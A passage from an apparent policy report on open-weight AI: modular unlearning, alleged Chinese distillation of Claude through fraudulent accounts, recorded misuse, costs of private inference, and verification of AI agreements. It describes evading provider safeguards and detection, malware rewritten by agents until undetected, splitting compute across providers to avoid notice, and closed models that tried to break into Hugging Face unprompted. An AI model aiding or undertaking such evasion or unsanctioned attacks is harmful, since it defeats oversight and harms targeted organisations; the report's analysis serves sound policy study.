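where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and always learns from them. The core, which holds general knowledge, learns from only some of them. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in its module. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of that knowledge. During training on general text, the researchers occasionally switched on a random module, so that the core would work well with or without it.

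Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to do equally well ÷ its total training steps.

A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one deleted topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Even a model never trained on a topic can score well above zero, because it learns a lot about language from its other training data.

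The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The text for each subject was about 0.25% of the size of the general data. GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did, with little loss of general ability. Because the four modules can be turned on or off in any combination, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A simpler method, which trains the core on filtered data and then adds each subject in a small attachment, did about as well on most tests.

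GRAM had a clear advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, as might happen with web text. Its ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the simpler method. With filtering, the whole model learned from the unlabelled virology text that the filter missed, whereas much of what GRAM learned from such text still went into its virology module.

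The researchers then tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens for each. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with unlearning recovered most of the lost knowledge. Resistance increased with model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, partly because the test kept the attacker's data the same while the training data grew. By the study's proportions, 500,000 tokens is about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest model, but only 0.2% of that used to train the largest. An attacker with a budget like the one Wallace and colleagues imagined could collect far more text, and Roland and colleagues expect that this would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

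The compute ratio can also make larger models look safer than they are. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. A frontier model with a ratio of 0.5 might perform better on virology than a small model trained on all the virology data.

Nobody has tried the method at frontier scale, and Roland and colleagues don't know how it interacts with the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They measured only how well the models predict text. For cybersecurity, that text was academic papers, so the experiment can't show whether deleting the module would stop a model from breaking into a computer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says that none of the company's production models uses the method.

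### Whether a release has to include the dangerous part

Releasing a model's weights probably does not always have to mean releasing dangerous biological knowledge. A developer could filter the training data or delete a module before publishing the weights, and an attacker would then have to find suitable data and train the missing knowledge back in. This would deter a novice more than a state or a well-funded group. There is much less reason to expect such methods to work for hacking, where open-weight models are already dangerous, because a model that writes and debugs software well has much of what it needs to attack it.

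These methods also prevent misuse only of the models they are applied to. If one developer removes virology knowledge from its model and another publishes an equally capable model that still has it, attackers will use the second. They could also train the first model on the second's outputs to restore what was removed. One unfiltered release could therefore undo much of the benefit of everyone else's filtering. A closed model with working safeguards would be harder to use as a teacher, because it should refuse to provide the training examples.

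This weakens one step of the argument against verifying AI development, the assumption that whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. That is true of refusals but only partly true of filtering and modules, which both take effect during training. If filtering and modules turn out to work on frontier models, an agreement could require developers to use them. Confirming compliance without relying on tests of the finished model would then require checking how it was trained.

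## Field reports of distillation and misuse

Outside controlled experiments, most evidence that developers copy frontier models comes from the companies that run those models, because they have the records of who sent which prompts. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused most of the leading Chinese open-weight developers of such copying.

### Anthropic's accusations

The first detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. The company accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, which spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than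 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with those of unrelated customers.

The alleged campaigns differed in size and aim. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training text. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. A grade gives the student model nothing to imitate, but the developer can use it in reinforcement learning to decide which of the model's own attempts to reward.

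Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Details this specific make a simple misunderstanding seem unlikely, but Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

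Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of June 10 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, or to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times a day later. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry.

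In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese developers, including SenseTime. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. If so, some of the exchanges were mainly for serving customers rather than collecting training data, though Moonshot could have kept the answers and trained on them later.

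### Washington's accusations and Beijing's reply

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo. He argued that copying lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The accusations became more specific after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke on July 21 of finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Claude Fable while evading detection. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, he also alleged that Moonshot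 had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover.

A watermark, in this sense, is a recognisable trace that one model's outputs leave in another. Unlike account records, a published test for such traces would show that the outputs had reached a finished model's training data. It wouldn't prove deliberate copying, because the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and any developer that trains on the web picks some of it up.

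China's Ministry of Commerce says that the accusations against the Chinese industry lack any actual evidence and have no legal backing, in CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In the industry's defence, the ministry cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and says that Chinese models already lead the world in some skills. It also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The short interval is a weak defence, because a developer that can redirect its traffic to a new model in a day, and needs only to fine-tune on the answers, doesn't need long to copy something from it.

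On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Beijing rejected these allegations as well.

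The Decoder suggests looking for signs of distillation in the models themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few good examples of that skill to learn from and might show the same pattern. The pattern would also appear if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking. A month later Z.ai, which faced the same accusations, introduced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A developer behind the leading labs can therefore become good at a skill that is very hard to collect from closed models, although copied coding skills may have helped.

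### What the exchange counts measure

In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China, compiled the accusations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP's total is at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. The figures come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they don't corroborate those disclosures, and SCSP describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Adding Anthropic's later figure for Moonshot raises the total to about 68 million exchanges.

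The number of exchanges matters less than how much useful text they contained. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. It also estimated that distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model requires around 4 billion tokens. The table applies that average of 7,700 tokens per exchange to every developer, which is crude because some exchanges were surely much longer than others.

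| Developer | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, at 7,700 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 222 billion |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 177 billion |

On these figures, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected far more data than a thorough distillation requires. DeepSeek's total is less than a third of Epoch AI's benchmark. That seems too small to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, unless the company used Claude mostly as a grader or relied on other companies' models.

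Attribution could be wrong in either direction. The resellers' customers also include professors, students, programmers and smaller resellers, according to Lawfare, so traffic from a suspicious network may not come from an AI developer. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how some resellers record their users' conversations and sell them. A developer could buy a large set of Claude's answers this way without opening an account, and Anthropic would have no reason to count that developer.

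The accusers also have interests in the outcome. The Senate received Anthropic's letter while the company was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, quotes Jay Ritter, an IPO expert, who thought the affair could make Anthropic look strategically important but would more likely make investors doubt its future profits. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want protection from copying, but also some reason not to publicize the copying. The company also wants tighter controls on chips, and its *2028* (2026) argues that these controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese progress comes from copying and smuggled chips, it isn't evidence that the controls have failed.

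A court could test the accusations, but a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026) that American companies have chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law gives them a clear claim. Both governments also have motives for their statements. The April memo appeared while President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing for trade talks, and China's Commerce Ministry was trying to prevent sanctions.

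### Borrowing in the other direction

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have launched products built on Chinese open-weight models. Fedasiuk says that American frontier companies also distil their Chinese competitors' open-weight models.

Building a product on an open-weight model is what its developer intended, so it isn't comparable to using fraudulent accounts. But the difference in how much evidence exists is partly due to what each developer can observe. Anthropic can count the prompts that reach its servers, while Moonshot has no way to detect an American company generating training data with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on its own chips. Even if American and Chinese companies copied each other equally, nearly all of the documented cases would involve Chinese companies copying American ones.

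If frontier developers take useful ideas and data from open-weight models, a slowdown among followers would also slow the frontier a little. The models of diffusion discussed earlier leave out this effect. It is probably small while the followers are months behind, because there is less to learn from weaker models.

### How much distillation explains

Evidence that a company copied a model doesn't show how much the copying helped. To study this, Epoch AI asks whether three ways of using compute more efficiently could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

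One way for trailing developers to catch up is to invent better methods. Poorer developers have a strong reason to economise, and DeepSeek has produced notable improvements. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies also pay the highest salaries, so Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate faster. Another way is to copy published or leaked ideas. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders also copy followers' ideas, and a developer that learns of a new method still has to spend months training with it.

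The third is to train on the leaders' outputs, which Epoch AI considers the most promising for a follower. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case. OpenAI's distilled "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals and do only somewhat worse on many tests. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold.

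A threefold saving offsets about half of a tenfold disadvantage, and a sixfold saving about 78%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. This suggests how large a setback a follower would suffer without new outputs to copy. It does not quite measure dependence as defined here, because it compares two developers at one moment and does not directly show the source of each year's progress. If the follower's compute doubled every six months, as frontier training compute has, it would need about nine and a half months to make up for losing a threefold saving. Better algorithms would shorten the delay, and a shortage of chips would lengthen it.

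Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models. A company that only copied other models would have little need for those experiments.

Fedasiuk argues that distillation explains less of China's AI progress than many people in Washington believe. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's method for coordinating many agents at once as the company's own invention. He accepts that distillation helps a developer get a model's reasoning started, and expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

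The timing of China's catch-up gives this view some support. SCSP's chart, based on Epoch AI's capability index, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. The US advisory dates the distillation campaigns from at least late 2024, so most of the catching up came before the period it documents. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't separate homegrown progress from copied.

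Moonshot and Alibaba probably get a meaningful part of their progress from copied outputs, on top of substantial research of their own. The evidence doesn't support treating followers as fully dependent on the frontier, and the large alleged volumes of copying make full independence just as hard to believe. The earlier models suggest that followers like these would slow down if the frontier did, but by less, so they would narrow the gap.

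### When access to models or chips changes

A sudden loss of access to a model could be better evidence about distillation than any count of exchanges. scaling01 notes that Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, which was released on July 16. That puts Fable's release on June 9. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because officials feared that foreign military intelligence might use them, and Anthropic disabled access to them worldwide. If Moonshot copied Fable for Kimi K3, it had to do so in those three days or in any time left between the return of access and July 16.

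A few days could have been enough, since Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. Three days at that rate would yield about 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. Data from Fable could have improved only the last stages of Kimi K3's training, because Moonshot must have begun the main training run well before Fable existed. Data from older Claude models could have contributed to earlier stages. Anthropic's September report on misuse mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is consistent with Kratsios's accusation.

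The suspension is a poor test of how much copiers depend on the models they copy. It affected only the newest models, and copiers could still use older Claude models or other companies' models, or train on answers they had already saved. Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows no obvious setback. It was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3.

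Anthropic's *2028* cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which earlier US export controls did not reach. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In November, The Business Times reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. The rule is too recent to have visibly affected Moonshot's releases.

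If the forecast is right, the average lag would grow even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot is the only leading open-weight developer and each of its models is 64 days behind the frontier at release. The lag would average about 155 days with six months between releases and about 246 days with a year between them. Another developer could prevent much of this increase by publishing a better model in between.

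The chip rule tests a different kind of dependence from the Fable suspension. A developer that needs American chips for its own research would slow down under the rule even if it had never copied an American model. Copying also takes chips, as Anthropic points out, so if Moonshot slowed down, it would be unclear whether its own research or its copying had suffered. A heavy need for chips is still encouraging for verification, because large data centres are much easier for inspectors to look for than saved copies of Claude's answers.

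To measure how much developers depend on frontier models, researchers would need a lasting loss of access to those models' outputs, with no change in the supply of chips. They could then compare developers that had copied heavily with those that had copied little, over at least two rounds of releases. If the heavy copiers' scores had been rising by 20 points a year and then rose by 10, while the others kept their pace, copying would have accounted for about half of the heavy copiers' progress. If both groups kept their pace, dependence would be low. If both groups slowed, that would suggest another cause, such as a general slowdown in research.

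### Recorded misuse and defensive use

Companies that run closed models publish the most detailed accounts of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved an espionage group whose behaviour matched that of a known Russian state-linked group. The group used Claude to run much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware, and if so rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it.

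In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One attacker used a victim's stolen access key to run Claude for around three weeks, so misuse can continue for some time even when a company is watching for it.

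These cyberattacks used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Open-weight models now match some of the Opus models on hacking tests, so attackers may be able to run similar operations that neither Anthropic nor anyone else could cut off. They would need to run the models reliably, though, and open-weight models still do relatively badly at long, multi-stage attacks.

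There is less public evidence of open-weight models being used for harmful or military purposes. SCSP finds documented Chinese state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic writes that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and to support offensive hacking. Governments would disagree about whether this is misuse or ordinary defence procurement. It also differs from the threat that makes open weights seem most dangerous, because the Chinese state could obtain a Chinese developer's model even if its weights were not public.

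In July, closed OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face without human direction. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and with the help of open-weight models. This is one of the clearest cases of open-weight models being used for defense. With an open-weight model, defenders can examine malicious code and confidential logs on their own machines, and no outside company can refuse the request or suspend the account halfway through.

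Closed models also have a larger published record of defensive use. Anthropic's *2028* reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But Anthropic has an obvious reason to publicise such results, while a hospital that checks its systems with an open-weight model has no particular reason to tell anyone.

### Why misuse of open-weight models rarely appears

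Anthropic could describe the Russian group's methods in such detail because the group's instructions passed through Anthropic's computers. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, its developer gets no record of the instructions. Investigators may find the malware or the stolen data, but they often can't tell from these whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If closed providers detect and report 40% of the first group, and investigators identify the model in 2% of the second, the public record will contain 40 attacks involving closed models and two involving open-weight ones. These percentages are invented, but any large difference in detection would distort the record in a similar way. No attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October, but this is therefore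 weak evidence that nobody had used it for one.

The bias also affects trends. As closed providers improve their safeguards, some attackers will presumably switch to open-weight models, so recorded cases may fall even if attacks don't. The absence of recorded malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos could mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers went elsewhere or that Anthropic missed them.

Better evidence could come from three sources. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can see prompts much as Anthropic does and could publish similar reports. Police sometimes seize attackers' computers and could record which models they find. Investigators could also look for traces that particular models leave in malicious code. These sources would still miss the most careful attackers, who run models on their own hardware and leave little behind. How many attackers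 can do that depends on how hard it is to run a capable model.

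## Estimates of what running a released model takes

Running a model privately requires chips with enough memory to hold its weights. The largest open-weight models need a data-centre server, which costs around $2,000 a day to rent. Smaller models run on a gaming computer but are less capable.

### Memory for one copy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot publishes most of them at 4 bits each, which is half a byte, so the weights should take up about

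2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The actual figure is 1.56 TB, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026), partly because some of the weights use 16 bits. When AMD divided the model among eight chips, each chip held about 205 gigabytes (GB), or 1.64 TB in total, because every chip needs its own copy of some parts. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. A conversation of one million tokens, the longest Kimi K3 supports, takes roughly another 15 GB per chip.

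Kimi K3 uses only about 103 billion of its parameters for each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

One current server is enough to run Kimi K3. NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of memory for its eight-chip DGX B300, which leaves room beyond the weights for about three conversations of a million tokens each, or many more short ones. The previous server, the DGX B200, has 1.4 TB, according to the hardware seller Exxact (2025), so Kimi K3 would need two. The best consumer card has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, so holding the weights alone would take 49 cards.

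A patient user could keep the weights on a fast drive and load experts as needed. By AMD's figures, the experts for one token total about 26 GB. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would take almost four seconds to load them for each token, so a 20,000-token answer would take about 20 hours. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would speed this up, but probably not enough for a long attack.

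The memory needed to run the best open-weight model is likely to grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3, but Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

### Rental prices

In October 2026, Thunder Compute found list prices for the B300 chip from $7.10 to $17.80 an hour. At those prices, eight chips would cost between $1,363 and $3,418 a day. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the going rate at $10.85 an hour on November 28, or $2,083 a day for eight chips.

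Some capable models need less. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 377 GB at 4 bits each. Two B300 chips could hold it, at a cost of about $520 a day.

Paying a company to run the model is often cheaper still. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so $2,083 would pay for about a billion input tokens or 208 million output tokens. Renting a whole server may cost more, but it keeps the prompts away from Moonshot.

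### Models that fit on a consumer card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single consumer graphics card to match frontier performance. It assumed that the card stores each weight in about 4 bits and also needs some memory for software and for 8,000 tokens of text. Under these assumptions, an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run a model with up to 40 billion parameters.

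The best models of that size matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, just over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

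Epoch AI has not published a newer edition, but later results suggest that small models have kept up on general benchmarks. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 42 on the Intelligence Index. According to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, this matched GPT-5 on its medium setting, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

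Its successor did better, coming within one point of GLM-5.2, a model 28 times as large (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Kimi K3 had scored 57 on the same index a month before. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. By this index alone, that had almost happened by August.

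### What a smaller model loses

The earlier index made Qwen3.8 27B look closer to the large models than it probably was. Kimi K3 has since dropped to 44 on the revised index, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the smaller model 20. If both new scores come from the same version of the index, Qwen3.8 27B went from 91% of Kimi K3's score to 45%. The most likely explanation is that small models had nearly caught up on the older tests but remain much weaker on the new ones.

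Limited knowledge is probably one weakness of Qwen3.8 27B, since a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. It is also slow, because it generates a lot of text before finishing a task. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 28.8 minutes per task, and an attack with many stages could take far longer.

Compressing a model has little effect on its performance up to a point. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, tested several compressed versions of the model, whose full weights are 55 GB. A 17 GB version with about 4 bits per parameter did as well as the original on a coding benchmark. It fit on a 24 GB card with room for about 64,000 tokens of text, far more than Epoch AI had assumed for a larger card. At around 1 bit per parameter, the model did no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions.

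This limits how far anyone can shrink Kimi K3, which is already mostly stored at 4 bits per parameter. At 1 bit, it would still need 350 GB of memory, or eleven RTX 5090s, and might perform much worse. Larger models may tolerate compression better than a 27-billion-parameter one, so Migdał's result is only a rough guide.

General scores don't show whether a small model could carry out a particular attack, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. If consumer hardware stays less than a year behind for such skills too, they will reach home computers soon after they first appear at the frontier.

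### One server, dozens and thousands

The table shows estimates of what it would take to run Kimi K3 at three scales. The estimates assume eight B300 chips per copy at $10.85 an hour each. The electricity estimates use NVIDIA's figure of 14.5 kilowatts per server and exclude cooling for the building.

| User | Copies | Chips | Electricity | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 8 | 14.5 kilowatts | $2,083 |
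| Criminal group | 24 | 192 | 348 kilowatts | $50,000 |
| State | 10,000 | 80,000 | 145 megawatts | $20.8 million |

One copy of a model can do several jobs at once. A server set up with AMD's instructions handles up to 64 requests at a time, each with up to about 16,000 tokens. Agents on long tasks each need more memory, so a server would run fewer of them.

When one person rents a server for a day, the provider has a record of the account and the payment, but nothing about the order is unusual. Some sellers make the customer harder to identify. In *Rent a B300 by the minute. Not the month*, the marketplace Clore.ai advertises eight-chip servers that customers can pay for in Bitcoin. At its lowest price, $4.77 per chip-hour, a server costs $916 a day.

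The person may not need to contact Moonshot either. Kimi K3's licence places conditions on some businesses that sell access to the model, but TechInformed reports that these don't apply to internal use. Inspectors looking for training runs would have no reason to notice a single server.

A criminal group's order for 192 chips, nearly enough to fill three of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, is more likely to attract attention than a smaller order. It may also be hard to place. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. Stewart reported in June that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

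The group could avoid a large order, though. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, whereas separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. The group could rent four servers from each of six providers, and none would see the whole operation unless they compared customer records. This would be somewhat less efficient, because Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 chips for serving many users, according to the hosting company Northflank.

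The group's main obstacle is money. Running 24 copies for a month would cost about $1.5 million, which only a very profitable operation could afford. Most criminals would probably settle for one or two servers.

Running 10,000 copies takes about as many chips as training a frontier model does on Barnett's estimate. A cluster this large is conspicuous because of its construction and electricity use. A state could divide the copies among 500 sites with 20 servers each, which would keep each site to about 300 kilowatts or less. It would still need 80,000 advanced chips, and inspectors could look for those in sales records even if they missed some of the buildings.

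Two thousand chips could run 250 copies of Kimi K3. Baker and colleagues' proposal applies only to thousands of chips, so anyone running fewer copies than that would probably go undetected. A provider could notice smaller operations only if it knew who its customers were and combined their orders.

These thresholds will shift as models become more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, in a year the work that now costs the criminal group $50,000 a day would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Some of the fall comes from competition between sellers, so the number of chips needed would fall more slowly. Even so, a limit based on the number of chips would gradually stop covering today's capabilities.

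### Why large-scale use is worth checking

Someone can therefore use a capability without leaving much trace if they need only one server, or perhaps a few dozen, but not if they need thousands. One server is enough for many of the worst kinds of misuse, so checks on large data centres would not stop them.

Running many copies matters more for what states and companies might do. A government could download an open-weight model and use thousands of copies to search a rival's networks for weaknesses. A register of training runs would not record this, although the chips would be easy enough to find. An agreement meant to reassure rivals about such operations would need to cover how large numbers of chips are used, as well as who trains new models.

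Automated AI research is another reason for verification. A developer could use thousands of copies of an open-weight model to improve its successor while keeping each training run below the reporting threshold. The developer would need chips to run the copies and additional chips for their experiments, so the project would be hard to hide from inspectors who count chips. Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting the project at this stage, before any efficiency gains let the developer move to smaller clusters.

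Finding the chips doesn't show what they are used for. Companies already run models for millions of customers, and a data centre serving them may look the same from outside as one running hacking agents. A state could also switch existing chips from one use to the other without buying or building anything. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips are running, which states may be reluctant to provide because the same computers handle private and commercially valuable information.

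## Verification proposals and the case for covering only the frontier

Inspectors who find a large cluster of chips still have to determine what its owner is using it for. Since 2024, researchers have designed several systems to do this. These systems focus on large training runs and large data centres, so they would mostly miss a person running a published model on a few chips. Frontier-only verification would deliberately leave such use unchecked and cover only the training of models more capable than any yet released.

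### What inspectors would look for

The earlier verification proposals were designed to detect forbidden training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods for detecting two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Someone who only downloads a finished model commits neither violation. Some of the methods need no help from the suspected country, while others need its permission or special hardware.

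Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model is genuine. One of the tools they favour limits the connections between groups of chips. Training depends on these connections much more than inference does, so a group of 128 chips with only a slow link to the outside could serve users but add little to a large training run. But its owner could still run any existing model, including an open-weight one with its safeguards removed.

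Scher and Thiergart also consider monitoring inference, which they think many policies would require. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. The most promising method they describe is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then watch that data centre closely. This can't work for published weights, because copies already exist outside the data centre.

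Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check whether operators have declared their chip uses accurately and whether there are any large undeclared uses. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could eventually verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

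This system would identify the models, data and code in use, so it could in principle reveal that a state was running thousands of copies of an open-weight model. It would therefore be useful against the mass use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, though it would still miss small users.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would need to install verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trust to process confidential information. The estimate already allows for rapid progress in algorithms and for developers who train one model across many small sites.

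*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also recommends moving controls to the chips, because published weights are so easy to copy.

### How one draft treaty treats released models

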